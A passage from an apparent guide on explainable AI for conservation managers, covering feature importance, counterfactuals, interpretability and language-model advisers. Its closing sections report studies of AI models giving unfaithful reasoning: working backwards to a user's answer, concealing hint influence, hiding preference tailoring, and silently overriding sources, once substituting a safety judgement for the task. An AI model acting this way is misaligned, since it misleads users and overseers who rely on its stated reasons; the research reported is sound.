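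Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict. For elevation, this keeps the shuffled values plausible for each site's temperature. But the score then measures only what elevation adds when the model already has the temperature. In a simulation where they knew the right answer, the importance of each of two inputs fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.9. Temperature and elevation could therefore both score close to zero even if the model needed at least one of them. Shuffling them together, so that each pair stays intact, would reveal this.

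Shapley values involve a similar choice. Suppose that half of all sites have both foxes and sparse cover, the other half have neither, and half of each group has a dry season. The average prediction is then 0.45. The software can vary foxes and cover independently, which creates sites that don't exist, with foxes and dense cover. Or it can keep them together by averaging the predictions for sites that match whichever inputs are known.

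| Comparison | Reference prediction | Foxes | Drought | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe site | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary site with foxes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All sites, inputs varied independently | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All sites, foxes and cover kept together | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the last row, foxes and cover get equal credit because knowing one tells you the other. Cover would get 0.10 even if the model ignored it and just added 0.40 for foxes. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs. Keeping inputs together gave credit to the seven unused ones.

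Researchers disagree about whether measuring feature importance should involve varying inputs independently or preserving the relationships between them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for varying inputs independently. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes preserving these relationships as standard, although doing so requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes the numbers should state those assumptions.

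Whether to vary correlated inputs independently or preserve their correlations should depend on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses land ownership should vary the inputs independently, because preserving the correlations can assign importance to an input that the model ignores. An ecologist who wants to know how much information a temperature record provides about a prediction should preserve the correlations. In either case, the supplier should state the reference, how the software treated correlated inputs, and whether it grouped any of them.

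### Heatmaps for images

For images, feature importance is usually shown as a heatmap. Bent and colleagues explain that methods such as Grad-CAM combine a neural network's internal maps of visual patterns with a measure of how strongly each pattern affects the output. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect of each pixel as a blank or blurred image gradually turns into the real one, so the starting image is another reference someone has to choose. LIME hides patches of the image and records how the output changes.

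Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, applied three of these methods to a harbour seal detector they had trained on drone images from Glacier Bay National Park. They then checked whether the pixel each method rated most important fell inside the boxes that people had drawn around the seals. It did for 125 of 132 boxes with LayerCAM, 122 with LIME and 92 with HiResCAM. The detector was the same each time, so the differences came from the explanation methods.

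When the detector mistook a patch of black ice for a seal, all three methods highlighted the ice, so the researchers knew which kind of background to add to the training data. But a heatmap shows only the location of the pixels that a method rates as influential. It can't show whether the detector responded to the outline of the ice or to its colour, and researchers need separate tests to establish that the detector used those pixels at all.

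### Uses in species distribution models

Ryo, Angelov and colleagues (2021) introduced many ecologists to these methods in *Explainable artificial intelligence enhances the ecological interpretability of black-box species distribution models*. They trained a random forest to predict where African elephants live from climate data. Permutation importance ranked rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year highest. But when they used LIME at three randomly chosen sites, wettest-quarter rainfall was not among the top five variables at any of them. LIME linked low predicted suitability to rainfall in the driest season at one site and to temperature at another.

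The mismatch between the two methods is weak evidence that the model relied on different variables in different places. The methods measure different things, so their results could differ even if the model used the same variables at every site. Climate variables are also correlated, so one measure of rainfall can substitute for another. Ryo and colleagues presented the analysis as a demonstration and noted that LIME's simple model didn't match the random forest perfectly.

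Most species distribution models need a full set of inputs to make a prediction, so Shapley software replaces missing inputs with values from elsewhere. To address this, Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability*, trained a neural network on 95,104 vegetation plots covering 12,738 plant species. They hid a random selection of inputs at each training step, so the network learned to predict from the rest.

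The difference was large when few inputs were available. With average temperature alone, a conventional network that filled the gaps with values from random plots had an average AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for MaskSDM and 0.82 for a network trained only on temperature. With 19 climate variables, random filling reached 0.85 and the other two methods reached 0.92. Filling the gaps from the most similar plots reached 0.91. Shapley values based on random filling can therefore reflect predictions much worse than the available inputs allow.

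Zbinden and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the model's accuracy, rather than a single prediction, among its inputs. With its full set of tabular inputs, the model scored 42.6 percentage points above guessing. Climate accounted for 9.3 of those points, location for 8.9, soil for 8.2, details of the survey plot for 7.0, topography for 4.7 and human influence for 4.5.

The grouping has a large effect on these figures. Longitude and latitude received 8.9 points as a group, but only 3.6 in total when all 61 inputs were scored separately. With six groups, location comes first in a sixth of the orders, where it gets credit for everything a model can learn from coordinates alone. That credit is 40.7 points, so those orders supply 6.8 of the 8.9. With 61 separate inputs, longitude comes first in only one order in 61, and in the others much of the credit has usually gone to climate or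 soil variables already.

The team also mapped the Shapley values for three plant species in Europe. Being near water seemed to raise a place's predicted suitability for holm oak and lower it for European blueberry. Unlike a global ranking, such a map can show a manager where the model's reasons look wrong to someone who knows the area.

### Why importance is not evidence for management

A large importance for foxes is evidence that the model uses fox records, but not that baiting foxes would save nests. Suppose foxes keep to roads, and ravens, on which the model has no data, eat most of the eggs along the same roads. Foxes would still have a Shapley value of 0.30, which would correctly explain the model. After baiting, the prediction for the site would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, but the ravens would still be eating the eggs. A manager who relied on the model to judge the result would think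 baiting had worked.

Real models also rely on stand-ins. In the plant study, longitude had the highest Shapley value of any individual input, but plants don't respond to longitude itself. It stands in for variables missing from the model. Ryo and colleagues point out that stand-ins can improve predictions, and that they cause trouble only when the correlations change. Management often changes them. Baiting, for example, would remove foxes from the roads but leave the ravens.

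The terminology makes this mistake easier. Shapley values are often called "interventional" when software computes them by varying the inputs independently, but the software changes only the numbers that go into the model, not the reserve. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for causal relationships among the inputs, such as drought thinning the cover that hides nests. However, the user must supply these relationships, and the results still describe effects on the prediction.

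Low importance is equally poor evidence that a factor doesn't matter. If foxes take eggs at every site, a model can't learn their effect by comparing sites, so foxes may be given no importance even though removing them would help. In the plant study, the direction a slope faces had an importance of zero. This surprised Zbinden and colleagues, who suspected that the data were too noisy at that scale.

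A feature may cause nest failure and still be a poor target for management. In the invented model, drought kills nests, but managers can't end a drought. Thickening the cover might cost less than baiting and last longer. To choose between these two actions, a manager needs to know how much each would change nest failure and what it would cost, and feature importance measures neither.

If foxes have a high importance score, the agency could test whether baiting helps by baiting a random selection of the eligible sites and comparing how many nests fail at baited and unbaited sites. It should count failed nests in the field, since the model would predict fewer failures at the baited sites whether or not more chicks survived.

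## Explaining a recommendation by what would have changed it

Drought and sparse cover had equal Shapley values in the nest-failure model, but only a change in cover would have stopped the system from advising baiting. A counterfactual explanation addresses the advice itself by stating a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2014 paper on a program that labelled websites as adult content. The explanation for each website was a set of words whose absence would have changed the label.

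### Finding the closest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to numerical data. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, f is the model and y′ is the output the user asks about. The first term penalises an output far from y′, and the second penalises moving far from the actual case. A program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because any one search can get stuck in a local minimum.

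The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far records typically lie from the middle value. Dividing by it puts foxes and percentages of cover on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

A nest model might use fox counts, with a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 10, and percentage cover, with a MAD of 5. If the advice would be reversed by either 20 fewer foxes or 15 more percentage points of cover, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 2 and 3, so the program reports the fox change. If the records came from a district where fox counts had a MAD of only 5, the fox change would have a distance of 4 and the program would report the cover change instead. The explanation would differ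 even though the model and the site were the same, so a supplier should say which records were used to calculate the MADs.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4 to get an average prediction, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the recommended distance, the same student needed a higher exam score and no change in grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the program also gave it values such as 0.3 and −1.0 until the researchers restricted it to those two values.

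Yes-or-no inputs cause another problem, because their MAD is usually zero and the formula then divides by zero. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, use the standard deviation in such cases. The original nest model has only three yes-or-no inputs, so we can try each change by hand:

| Change at the dry, sparse site with foxes | Prediction | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Bait |
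| Wet season | 0.60 | Bait |
| Dense cover | 0.50 | Don't bait |
| No foxes | 0.30 | Don't bait |

Either removing the foxes or making the cover dense would reverse the advice, but a wet season would not. If the agency raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.65, a wet season would reverse the advice too, although the Shapley values would stay the same.

### Explanations without access to the model

Counterfactuals appeal mainly because a supplier can provide them without disclosing how the model works, and anyone who can run the model can check them. A student would learn little from the 941 weights in even the law-school network. Wachter and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision need to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change next time, and that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. For instance, a landholder who learns that one old sighting led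 to a restriction can check whether the sighting was a mistake.

A counterfactual shows only some of the factors a decision depends on. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which proved that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but race could still have affected their predictions. An auditor who suspects that a model uses land ownership should therefore change ownership alone and check whether the recommendation changes, rather than wait for ownership to appear in a counterfactual.

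Each counterfactual also reveals a point near the boundary where the advice changes. *Exploiting explanations for model extraction via knowledge distillation* examines how outsiders can use explanations to copy a model. For an agency that plans ranger patrols, the more immediate worry is that a poacher could use a counterfactual to choose a route.

### Which changes to report

The closest change may describe a site that could not exist, such as one with dense cover a month after a severe fire. Some programs therefore look for counterfactuals that resemble real records. FACE, for example, requires a chain of real records between the actual case and the counterfactual. DiCE looks for a varied set of counterfactuals but, as *PAR* (2026) points out, doesn't explicitly require them to be plausible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals are plausible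 and respect limits on what people can change. An agency comparing such programs could use the measures in Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues' *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. It measures how often a method finds a valid counterfactual, how many inputs the counterfactual changes and by how much, and how realistic the result is.

A change can be plausible even if nobody can make it. Managers can't end a drought, so a program that helps them plan should leave the season fixed. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that restrictions like this can rule out every counterfactual. If the season were the only input allowed to change in the nest model, no counterfactual would exist, because a wet season still gives 0.60. The program should then report that it found none, and not relax the restriction without telling the user. An auditor, however,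 also needs to see changes that nobody can make. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals that changed race were the most important finding, even though nobody can change their race to get a better prediction.

Many cases have several valid counterfactuals, and the supplier's choice of which to show can influence the reader's decision. A manager who hears only that removing foxes would reverse the advice may never consider thickening the cover. The supplier of the nest model can list both, but a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million input combinations, so its supplier has to select. A reasonable rule is to show the closest counterfactual for each action the agency could take, and to say when there isn't one.

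### When the supplier retrains the model

Thickening cover takes years, and the supplier may retrain the model in the meantime. Retraining can invalidate a counterfactual because the search is for the smallest change that would alter the recommendation, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary. Dense cover brings the nest prediction to 0.50, which is 0.05 below the threshold. If retraining raised that prediction by 0.06, the system would still advise baiting. Removing the foxes leaves a larger margin of 0.25.

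Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals remain valid after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine and credit) and tested each network's counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of it. On the cancer data, 96 per cent of counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after small random changes to the network's weights, but only 50 per cent did after retraining from a new random start. For APΔS, a method that guarantees a high probability of validity under small weight changes, the share fell from 94 to 11 per cent. A supplier's claim that its counterfactuals are "robust" therefore means little unless the supplier specifies the kind of change.

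The most reliable method, RobX, kept at least 99.4 per cent of its counterfactuals valid under every kind of change by requiring larger changes to the inputs. On the credit data, a stricter setting of RobX made the input changes about 43 per cent larger without making the counterfactuals more reliable. In a reserve, that could mean planting far more shrubs for no extra assurance. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that lets the user control this trade-off by setting how strongly a group of plausible models must agree, on average, that the counterfactual would work.

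Managers can't hit an exact percentage of cover. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that finds whole regions of valid counterfactuals, so a manager could aim for a range.

Stability isn't always desirable. If new records show that dense cover does little for nests, the old counterfactual should no longer hold. Stability also doesn't matter to a landholder contesting last year's decision, who needs a counterfactual from the version of the model that produced the advice. The agency should therefore keep old versions.

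### Changing an input and changing the reserve

Wachter and colleagues hold every other input constant and use no causal model. In a real reserve, however, rain thickens the cover. Changing only the season to wet lowers the nest prediction from 0.70 to 0.60, which leaves the advice the same. If the cover also becomes dense, the prediction falls to 0.40 and the advice changes. The statement "A wet season would not have changed the advice" therefore holds only when the season is the sole input changed, and it is wrong about a real wet season, in which the cover would thicken too.

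*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a similar example about a loan. The bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. A counterfactual that changes only one input would require a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in the applicant's position save 30 per cent of their salary, a rise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 in savings, which is just enough. A counterfactual can also suggest a change that doesn't work. For example, a model might suggest moving a rice paddy uphill to increase its yield, but higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield might not rise. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs don't affect the others.

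Lending is an easier case than conservation because the applicant wants the model's output to change, and gets the loan when it does. Changing a prediction does nothing for a nest. To move from a counterfactual to a management plan, an agency needs to know:

- how far the action changes the input it targets, since baiting may halve the foxes without removing them;
- which other inputs change as a result, for instance because rabbits multiply once the foxes are gone and graze the cover;
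- how nest failure responds, including to causes missing from the model, such as ravens.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020) shows that nobody can guarantee the result of an action without the true equations linking the variables, which agencies rarely know exactly. The paper proposes two ways to find actions that will probably work when people know little more than which variables affect which. One averages over many plausible sets of equations and assumes that unmeasured influences add normally distributed random variation. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on similar individuals.

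Ecologists already make estimates like these and also call them counterfactuals. *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions* (2025) is a guide to estimating a project's effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Shmueli and colleagues use an if–then statement to distinguish these estimates from counterfactual explanations. An evaluator fixes the "if" (no baiting) and estimates the "then" (how many nests would have failed), whereas a counterfactual explanation is found by fixing the "then" (different advice) and searching for an "if" that would produce it. A contract for "counterfactual analysis" should specify which is required, because the term covers both.

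A counterfactual can still suggest what to test. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that researchers could in theory alter a real object to match the counterfactual and see whether the outcome changes, but that this is rarely practical with patients. Habitats are easier to alter, so an agency could test thicker cover, like baiting, in a randomised trial.

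### Environmental uses

There are few published environmental uses of counterfactuals, and none appears to come from a conservation agency's own decisions. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for land cover mapping* (2023) reports their use on land-cover maps made from satellite images, and *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) applies them to faults in water supply networks.

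In the study closest to a management decision, *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025) looked for changes that would improve a US county by two of seven categories on the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental quality index. Their method favours routes through combinations of conditions common in the data. For Los Angeles, it suggested better infrastructure and water quality, including lower concentrations of two pesticides. In highly urban counties, the improvements tended to come with a slight decline in a sociodemographic score that includes housing, a side effect that a simpler method sometimes missed. Valero-Leal and colleagues call the results policy proposals, but their model learned correlations, and they leave causality to future work.

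Some ecologists start from the action instead. The US Geological Survey's *Maps of habitat suitability improvement potential for the Gunnison Sage-grouse* (2024) uses existing habitat models for six small populations of this bird in Colorado. It changes the habitat inputs to simulate restoration work, such as increasing sagebrush, and maps how much the predicted suitability rises. USGS reports that the same treatment could have very different results at seemingly similar sites. This is more useful to a manager than a search for the closest change because every option on the map is something a crew can do, although the gains are still only predictions.

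### Why bait now and not survey first?

A manager who asks this question wants a comparison of two actions, which a change to the fox count can't provide. When the advice comes from a Markov decision process, the system has already calculated a value for each action. Suppose these are the values for the marsupial reserve this autumn:

| Action now | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bait | 42 |
| Survey | 41 |
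| Do nothing | 30 |

The bare recommendation "bait" would be the same if surveying were worth only 5. The values show a strong case for baiting over doing nothing but a very weak one for baiting over surveying. If this year's baiting cost two points more than the model assumes, surveying would rank first. The agency could recalculate the values with other plausible estimates of how many marsupials foxes kill, and count how often the order changes. In a near tie, the manager can reasonably decide based on something outside the model, such as neighbours' objections to poison.

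Surveying is worth more than doing nothing in this example, so the numbers have to come from a model with hidden states. Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues used such a model in *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* to work out when managers should protect a species that may no longer be there, and when they should look for it. An explanation of a survey's value should specify which result would change the next action.

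The values don't show which outcomes the manager is choosing between. Baiting could be worth 42 because it reliably produces a moderate outcome, or because it has an equal chance of producing 84 or 0. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) points out that nobody can recover the expected future from an action's value alone. For the last population of a species, the chance of losing everything may matter more than the average.

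*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) therefore turns the user's question into an alternative policy, simulates both that policy and the recommended one, and reports the differences in terms the user knows. For the reserve, the comparison could cover the number of marsupials after ten years, the chance of extinction and the money spent.

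One simulated future is not enough to compare a recommended policy with a user's alternative. In a search problem from *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024), a user's plan scored higher than the optimal policy in one run (334 to 270) because the user knew where the target was. On average across all the target's possible locations, the optimal policy found it about twice as often as the user's plan.

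A system could also recommend every action that is nearly as good as the best. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for treating sepsis, so that doctors could weigh side effects and patients' wishes when several doses were about equally good. With a margin of 5 per cent, the cut-off in the reserve is 39.9 points, so a simple filter would offer both baiting and surveying. But the survey is worth 41 points only if the manager makes the best choice in every later year. A manager who gave up one point every year, with a discount factor of 0.9, would lose ten points and end up with 32. Tang and colleagues avoid this by deciding which actions to offer now on the assumption that the worst permitted choices will be made later.

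## Examining the internals of neural networks and language models

Most of the methods described so far change a model's inputs and record its outputs. Researchers with access to a neural network's internal numbers can also study how it gets from input to output. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another, but people can rarely interpret a single activation.

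### Probes and features

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations, such as whether part of a photograph shows an eye. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can test only for concepts a researcher has already thought of. It can show that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe might detect grass from a bird classifier's activations even if the grass had no effect on which species the classifier reported.

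Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network without needing labeled examples. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several. Suppose an image network has only two neurons. Blue feathers raise the first by 1, a crest raises the second by 1, and grass raises both by 0.7. If both neurons read 0.7, the picture could show grass or a bird that is slightly blue and slightly crested.

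An autoencoder learns a large set of features like these and tries to rebuild the activations from only a few of them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, fⱼ is the strength of feature j (never negative), and λ is the price of using features. In the example, both readings rebuild the activations exactly. But grass costs λ, while blue feathers and a crest cost 1.4λ, so training favours grass. That would be the wrong reading for a pale blue bird on bare rock.

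Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess about what the feature represents, and they test it by changing the feature and seeing how the model's output changes.

### Blue jays, fish and butterflies

Stevens and colleagues did this with CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, and an autoencoder with 24,576 features. In a photograph that the model classified as a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature that was also strong in other images of blue feathers. They then:

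1. rebuilt the image's activations from its features and recorded what the rebuilt version missed;
2. lowered the "blue feathers" feature and rebuilt the activations again;
3. added back what the first rebuilding had missed, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not affect the result;
4. ran the rest of the model on the altered activations.

The model then predicted a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Unlike a heatmap, this test showed that the wing's colour mattered. It could also show whether the harbour seal detector mistook black ice for a seal because of the ice's colour or outline. However, Stevens and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not measure how often such changes have the expected effect.

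Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well the features that autoencoders learn match known anatomy. They trained autoencoders on 56,300 fish images without labels for body parts, then compared the features with experts' outlines of body parts in 4,600 other images. For 70 per cent of the parts, at least one feature had an average precision of 0.3 or more, a lenient threshold on a scale where 1 is perfect. Parts that covered little of the images were harder to recover. An autoencoder could therefore miss a rare marking that distinguishes a threatened species.

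The team also studied *Heliconius* butterflies, whose species mimic one another so closely that people struggle to tell them apart. For each of three pairs of mimics, they ranked features by

selectivity = 2 × |A − 0.5|

where A is the probability that the feature is stronger in a random image of one butterfly than in a random image of the other. A butterfly specialist on the team then examined the top five features for each pair. In all three pairs the highest-ranked feature matched a trait that biologists already use, such as the position of the red patch on the forewing. Between three and five of the top five did so. The ranking also turned up a mislabelled specimen.

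Beattie and colleagues note that these are rediscoveries, and they did not alter any feature to see whether a species prediction changed. The method can suggest traits for an expert to examine, but it hasn't yet explained why a classifier identified a particular butterfly.

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder to find distinctive body parts in 19,000 insect and spider images, and a language model to write 80,000 descriptions of them. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions, and Pahuja and colleagues report that the ratings confirmed the descriptions were biologically plausible. Plausible descriptions may still be of little use for identification. For example, two published descriptions of spiders from different genera both call the legs "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented".

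None of the three studies examined a detector that a conservation agency relies on.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

A single feature is at most one step in a computation. Circuit tracing tries to connect the steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In the first example, the model correctly completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

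The team first built what the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original network using 30 million features that people can interpret. They ran the prompt through it and calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and the answer. They then discarded weak connections, named the remaining features from the texts that activated them, and grouped those with similar meanings. The resulting diagram had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" too, so the model was also using a shortcut.

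A diagram of the replacement model might be wrong about the original, so the team tested it by intervening in the original:

| Change inside Claude 3.5 Haiku | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

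The last result is the strongest evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the naming and grouping, cites work that found a very similar process in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

A medical example is closer to the advice a manager might want. Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked it which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the team suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

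The team found another case harder to interpret. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish two heart conditions, but the team couldn't tell whether the model had chosen it for that reason. A manager could have the same doubt about a model that recommends a survey.

### Language models as conservation advisers

Managers are more likely to ask a language model about published evidence than to have anyone trace its circuits. *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (Iyer, Christie and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this use. It compared ten models with six experts on questions from Conservation Evidence, a database that summarises studies of whether conservation actions work. The database covers 2,250 actions with at least one study each.

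A language model used the summaries to write multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two researchers narrowed these down to 45 clear questions with one correct answer each. The six experts belonged to the team that compiled the database and could search it as they answered. A separate program searched the database for the models and gave them two summaries with each question.

The experts averaged 94.8 per cent. With the best search method, the models scored between 86.7 and 97.8 per cent, and only the weakest did significantly worse than the experts. Each question was worth 2.2 percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small difference. The experts took a median of about two minutes and 20 seconds per question, while the models answered almost instantly.

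Iyer and colleagues also gave the models a larger set of 1,867 questions that nobody had checked individually. The table shows the best and worst models on this set.

| Material supplied with the question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Two summaries found by keyword | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Two summaries found by similarity of meaning | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Two summaries found by combining both methods | 90.2% | 80.1% |
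| The correct summary only | 95.3% | 90.4% |

GPT-4o gained about 20 points from the combined search, twice its lead over the weakest model. An agency should therefore examine the search system at least as closely as the choice of language model. The models did worse on some topics, including reptiles, butterflies and moths, and invasive freshwater species.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the exam covers only part of an adviser's job. Each exam question has one correct answer in one database, unlike a practical question such as "Should we bait foxes here this autumn?", for which the nearest study may concern another predator on another continent. Ammar and colleagues warn that language models can produce persuasive but misleading syntheses that hide uncertainty. They also recommend testing models on material published after their training, because a model may have memorised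 older answers. The Conservation Evidence website is free to read, so memorisation may account for some of the 69.8 per cent score.

### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This explanation is in plain language and comes with every answer, but a model can write down steps it did not follow. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. It presented this as a calculation, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

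Hint tests look for this behaviour without opening the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran one on 12 open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

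The method began with a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who showed that suggested answers could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained specifically to reason at length. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent.

Young's 2026 figures are higher, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with 69.7 per cent overall. They don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. The figures also depend on how the reasoning is judged, and a second method gave 82.6 per cent overall for the same answers.

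The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

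Models least often acknowledged the two types of hint most likely to occur in an agency, where staff mention what a senior ecologist thinks or return to an earlier conversation. Staff who read only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

An AI adviser that searches files may also find someone's preferences in them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. When an answer matched those views, they checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor it. For every model, such decisions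 appeared less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The written reasoning in these pairs was 96 per cent as similar as in pairs where the answers agreed, so readers can't learn much from it about why the answer reversed. GPT-4o was the exception; its reasoning did change.

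Baker and colleagues have argued that a written chain of thought can help people catch bad behaviour even when it is incomplete. A manager who reads in it that the model followed the director's preference has good grounds to re-examine the recommendation. But if the director isn't mentioned, the manager can't conclude that the preference had no effect.

### Reasons and citations

In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, a chain of thought is presented as a rationale, while a citation can supply a justification, which may be sound whether or not it affected the model. A manager deciding whether to bait foxes mostly needs to know whether baiting is likely to work, and a trial report that someone can read is better evidence of that than the model's account of its own reasoning.

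Citations given by a language model also need checking. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Their tracing suggested that recognising his name had partly suppressed the features that normally lead to an "I don't know" response.

Even when an answer is correct and the documents supplied with it are real, other documents may support it better. In the 45-question exam, the best search method found the source summary for 40 questions, but GPT-4o answered 44 correctly, so it got at least four right without the summary the question was based on. Iyer and colleagues suggest that related summaries often contain the same information. The model may also have learned some answers in training.

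A model can also depart from a source it has been given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models instructed to stay faithful to a source and found that some overrode the source without saying so. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, but it had replaced the task with a judgement about safety. An agency that asks for a summary of evidence on poisoning or culling should compare the summary with the original studies.

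For each claim that affects a decision, someone at the agency should open the cited source and check:

- whether it exists and supports the claim;
- whether the species, habitat and method are close enough to the agency's own;
- whether the same database contains studies that found otherwise.

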